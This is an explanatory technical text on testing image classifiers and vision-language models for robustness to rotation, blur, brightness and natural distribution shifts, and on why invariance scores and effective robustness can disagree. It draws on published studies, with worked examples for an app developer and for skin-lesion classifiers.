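If a network has learned to handle rotation in general, it should recognise rotated objects from categories that appeared only upright in training. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (Jang, Zaidi and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 12 types of change. During training, some categories appeared both changed and unchanged, and the others only unchanged. The researchers then tested the networks on changed images from both groups.

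The networks recognised changed images from categories they had seen changed in training. For the other categories, the result depended on the type of change. Seeing a few categories with changed colours was enough for the networks to recognise colour-changed images from the rest. With blur, accuracy on the other categories rose markedly as more categories were blurred in training. With rotation, it rose by only a few percent, even when the networks had seen many categories rotated.

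The rotation result comes from photographs of faces, with each person as a category, rotated by as much as 90 or 180 degrees. Invariance to small tilts may transfer better, and invariance to rotations within the image plane did transfer between objects in the experiment by Cooper and colleagues.

When the training set included changed images from only a few categories, the networks used the change as a clue to the category. They recognised changed images from those categories almost perfectly, but often assigned changed images from other categories to them. If the app's developer rotated only the training pictures of mugs, the classifier could learn to classify tilted pictures as mugs. The developer should therefore apply augmentation to every class whose label stays correct afterwards.

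### Keeping a change out of training

To find out whether training taught more than the tested change, the developer can hold something back:

1. List every change used in training, including the cropping, mirroring and colour changes that training software often applies by default.
2. Hold back some classes, part of the range or a whole transformation family. For example, never rotate the chairs, or train on rotations of up to 10 degrees and test up to 30.
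3. Train one version with augmentation and one without, and compare them on whatever was held back.

A family of changes held back for testing should not be too similar to one used in training. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, say that two changes overlap if training on one also helps against the other. They used this overlap to sort 40 changes into six groups, including spatial changes, blurs, lighting and colour. Across 21 models, the average correlation between robustness to one change and robustness to another was 0.67 within a group, but only 0.10 between groups. A classifier trained on one kind of blur may therefore do well on another kind without being robust to changes from other groups.

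Common image changes are almost impossible to keep out of the training data when models learn from huge collections of web pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures in one such collection that resembled the blurred, noisy and compressed images of ImageNet-C. They therefore invented six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny pictures of similar colours. They tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the vision models had similarly high scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but differed widely on the new distortions.

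Part of that spread comes from difficulty rather than novelty, because Li and colleagues made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard model could only guess. Exposure to common distortions also can't fully explain good scores, since the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on the new distortions. Exposure helps the app's developer if users' pictures contain the same changes. It becomes a problem only if the developer takes a good brightness score as evidence of robustness to other changes.

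### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) provides the main historical evidence on natural shifts. The study covers 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some using unedited pictures and others edited ones. The unedited pictures came from ImageNetV2; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; two video collections; and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. The edits included adversarial noise and 38 other types, with brightness changes among them but not rotation.

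They found that a fair comparison has to take ordinary accuracy into account. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80 percent on the standard test set to 75 percent on new pictures, and another's falls from 90 to 76 percent. The second model loses 14 points and the first only 5, so the second model's one-point lead on the new pictures may be due only to its higher ordinary accuracy.

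Taori and colleagues therefore estimate how accurate a model should be on new pictures, given its accuracy on the standard test set. They fit a line to the results of 78 ordinarily trained models, after stretching the scale so that differences near 0 and 100 percent count for more. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2. They then define:

effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy expected from the line

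Suppose the line gives 69 percent for the first model in the example, which has 80 percent ordinary accuracy, and 80 percent for the second, which has 90 percent. The first model then has an effective robustness of 75 − 69 = 6 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Suppose special training lowers a model's ordinary accuracy from 80 to 70 percent and its accuracy on new pictures from 69 to 62 percent. If the line gives 58 percent for a model with 70 percent ordinary accuracy, the effective robustness is 4 points, but users get more wrong answers than before. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on new pictures after the special training, which is −7 points here.

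#### Little transfer from edited to new pictures

Most training methods designed to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on new pictures. These are the correlations between the models' robustness to edits and their effective robustness on four sets of unedited pictures:

| New pictures | Average over ordinary edits | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | -0.05 |
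| ObjectNet | -0.01 | -0.26 |
| Single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Single frames from YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The finding of little or no transfer fits ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet better than the video frames, where correlations are higher. Those higher correlations are less certain because the two video sets are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 pictures. They still suggest that how useful an edited test is depends on which new pictures it is meant to predict performance on.

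Training on much larger and more varied collections of pictures helped most widely, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case among highly accurate models trained this way, accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Augmentation sometimes helped on only one test set. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures raised its accuracy on the YTBB-Robust frames by 6.3 points, perhaps because web videos are compressed too. In the ImageNet-ES experiment, augmentation that helped on digital changes did not help on photographs of a screen.

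#### Consistency between video frames

Neighbouring video frames can be used to test a classifier's consistency without editing any images. The camera and the object move slightly between frames, but the object stays the same. Taori and colleagues used groups of frames that looked alike to people, each made up of one frame from a video and up to 20 of its nearest neighbours. They counted a video as correct only if the model classified every frame in the group correctly. This measures robust accuracy with real variation instead of simulated settings.

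Models trained against small adversarial pixel changes were a partial exception to the lack of transfer. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the ResNet-50s trained this way had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, respectively. Although their accuracy fell less between the single frame and the worst frame, they made so many more errors on single frames that an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the worst frame. The Noisy Student network that did well on objects in unusual poses had both high accuracy and positive effective robustness on both sets.

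The app's developer can run the same test by filming each object for two seconds with a handheld phone. Each video needs only one label.

### Evidence that synthetic tests can predict

Laugros and colleagues argue that the choice of edits matters. They built thousands of small benchmarks from their 40 changes and compared how much accuracy 21 models lost on each benchmark with how much they lost on five sets of new pictures. The table compares their largest balanced benchmarks, with three changes from each of the six groups, with two existing ones:

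| New pictures | Balanced selection | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic versions of objects | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

Benchmarks made up of six image changes had an average correlation of 0.668 when the changes came from two groups, and 0.716 when they came from all six groups. A test of only rotation and brightness covers two groups, spatial changes and lighting, so adding blur, a colour change and noise could make it more informative.

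The balanced selection's average lead over ImageNet-C is small for a study of 21 models, where a 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.47 to 0.89. Its lead is larger on drawings and artistic versions, but both existing benchmarks predict performance on ImageNetV2 better. ImageNet-P, which counts how often a model's prediction changes between neighbouring settings, is the best predictor for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the two sets most like ordinary photographs.

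Deng and colleagues found even stronger correlations with Effective Invariance, their score that combines agreement with confidence. Across 150 models, the rotation score's correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 on the standard ImageNet test set and on sets such as ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The score needs no labels, so a developer could use it to choose between models with only unlabelled pictures from the new setting.

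### How both results can be true

The studies measure different things. Deng and colleagues correlate invariance with accuracy on other pictures, while Taori and colleagues first subtract the accuracy that they would expect anyway. Three invented models show how much this matters:

| Model | Invariance score | Ordinary accuracy | Expected on new pictures | Measured on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
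| A | 0.50 | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| B | 0.60 | 80% | 69% | 69% |
| C | 0.70 | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The invariance score correlates perfectly with accuracy on new images across the three models. But all three have an effective robustness of zero, meaning that their accuracy on new images is exactly what their ordinary accuracy predicts, so the invariance score adds nothing to the prediction.

The same explanation may apply to the results of Laugros and colleagues, who compare losses of accuracy without subtracting an expected loss. Although they report checking that the models had comparable ordinary accuracy, the models range from the small ResNet-18 to the much larger ResNeXt-101, so better models may lose less accuracy in both kinds of test. This would help explain why ImageNet-C has a correlation of 0.857 with ImageNetV2 in their study, while Taori and colleagues report 0.24 for a similar set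 of edits.

Whether a good score predicts performance also depends on the type of new picture. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, distinguish rare conditions within one source of pictures from a change of source. A steeply tilted photograph from the app's own building shows a rare condition, while photographs from another building, with different furniture and signs, come from a new source. Rotation and brightness tests imitate rare conditions, so they are more likely to predict performance on tilted or dim pictures from the same building than on pictures from another one.

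The invariance score is useful to the developer if it helps to choose between versions with equal ordinary accuracy. Suppose versions 2.1 and 2.2 both classify 94 percent of ordinary photographs correctly but score 97 and 91 percent for consistency. If version 2.1 also does better on 1,000 new photographs, and the higher-scoring version does better in several other such pairs, the score adds information that ordinary accuracy doesn't provide.

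### Why raising the score may not help

A correlation across models does not show that raising one model's score will make it more accurate on new images. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to brightness changes predicted performance on new datasets better than robustness to many other edits did. But models trained on brightness changes had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. Something else, such as more varied training data, may help a model with both brightness changes and new images.

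Deng and colleagues saw a similar difference between training methods when they compared 14 ResNet-50s trained with various kinds of augmentation to three trained on more pictures. The augmented networks followed the general trend between invariance and accuracy on the standard test set and on ImageNet-R, but not on ImageNet-A. The three trained on more pictures followed it on all three sets.

Deng and colleagues also warn that the trend may not hold for networks designed to be invariant to rotation. Hölzl and colleagues' experiment supports this warning, since their perfectly invariant network was less accurate than the ordinary one on photographs of scenes. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* reports that a design change reduced the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05, but describes ordinary accuracy only as "competitive".

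Training on synthetic images can still help with real ones. When Dünkel and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 on equal parts of ImageNet photographs and generated pictures with changes such as snow, its accuracy improved on a set of real pictures with similar changes and did not fall significantly on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Finding out whether a particular augmentation helps requires testing models trained with and without it on new pictures.

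### Tests of current large models

Vision-language models handle many common edits well. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that this is because their training pictures already contain such changes. A mild-looking edit can still cause more errors than a severe-looking one, as Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested 11 models under 133 settings, including rotation and brightness. On MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, these were the average losses for nine of the models:

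- Strong darkening cost 1.6 percentage points.
- Weak glass blur, which looks mild, cost 8.1 points.
- Turning the picture upside down by mirroring it vertically did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded changes at full strength.

The last result may overstate the number of real failures, because mirroring can change the correct answer to a question about positions.

Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2 percent of the MMBench questions correctly with the picture and 42.0 percent without it. On a harder set, MMMU-Pro, it scored 35.2 percent with the picture and 23.8 percent without it. A model can lose little accuracy on edited pictures because it hardly relies on them, so Saxena and colleagues divide the loss by the accuracy gained from seeing the picture. A 6-point loss is an eighth of that gain on MMBench but about half on MMMU-Pro.

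Accuracy can rise on edited pictures while the model becomes less reliable. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models under 19 types of change. Mild changes sometimes raised accuracy because models switched from wrong to right answers, but these switches were unstable. In other cases, a model kept its answer but had less support for it. Sui and colleagues chose questions on which edits affected the predictions, so such cases are probably less common in ordinary use.

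The strong link between accuracy and invariance in ImageNet classifiers may not extend to vision-language models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 types of edit and seven sets of questions, on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. Testers should therefore measure both for these models instead of inferring one from the other.

Current models also fail on pictures that differ from the test set in content. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, generated such pictures as follows:

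1. Start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and have a language model add another object, a description or a new setting.
2. Discard captions that a second language model finds implausible, and generate a picture from each of the others.
3. Keep only pictures in which a detection program finds the dragonfly.
4. Choose the picture on which ResNet-50 does worst, and repeat the process from its caption, up to three times.

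Accuracy fell by about 45 percent for image classifiers and about 23 percent for vision-language models. After three rounds, the classifiers scored 22.6 percent on the generated pictures, compared with 27.1 percent on ImageNet-A photographs of the same classes.

The method selects pictures that a model gets wrong, so these figures do not estimate the error rate on typical new photographs. Selection can also distort comparisons between models. On ImageNet-A, which consists of ResNet-50's errors, Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 did little better than chance, while among stronger models each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Still, models much stronger than the ResNet-50 used to select the generated pictures also made errors on them, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses.

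### Skin-lesion classifiers

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, researchers tested networks that recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, about as well as dermatologists do. The networks gave inconsistent predictions for repeated photographs taken in the same setting and after simple edits such as rotation. The edits led to false alarms or missed melanomas for 6.5 to 22 percent of lesions, depending on the test set.

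Rotation is a fair test here because a skin lesion has no upright position. The repeated photographs matter more for judging the method because they show that predictions are also inconsistent on unedited images. As another safeguard, *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification* also tested its classifiers on pictures from a separate collection, because the edits are artificial.

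A clinic could check whether rotation identifies the patients whose results are unreliable. It would photograph 200 lesions twice and rotate the first photograph of each. Suppose rotation changes the prediction for 30 lesions. If the two photographs get different predictions for 18 of those 30 lesions (60 percent) but only 10 of the other 170 (6 percent), a prediction that changes under rotation would be a good reason to take another photograph or ask a dermatologist. If the two rates were about the same, the rotation test would be of little use for deciding which patients need a second look.
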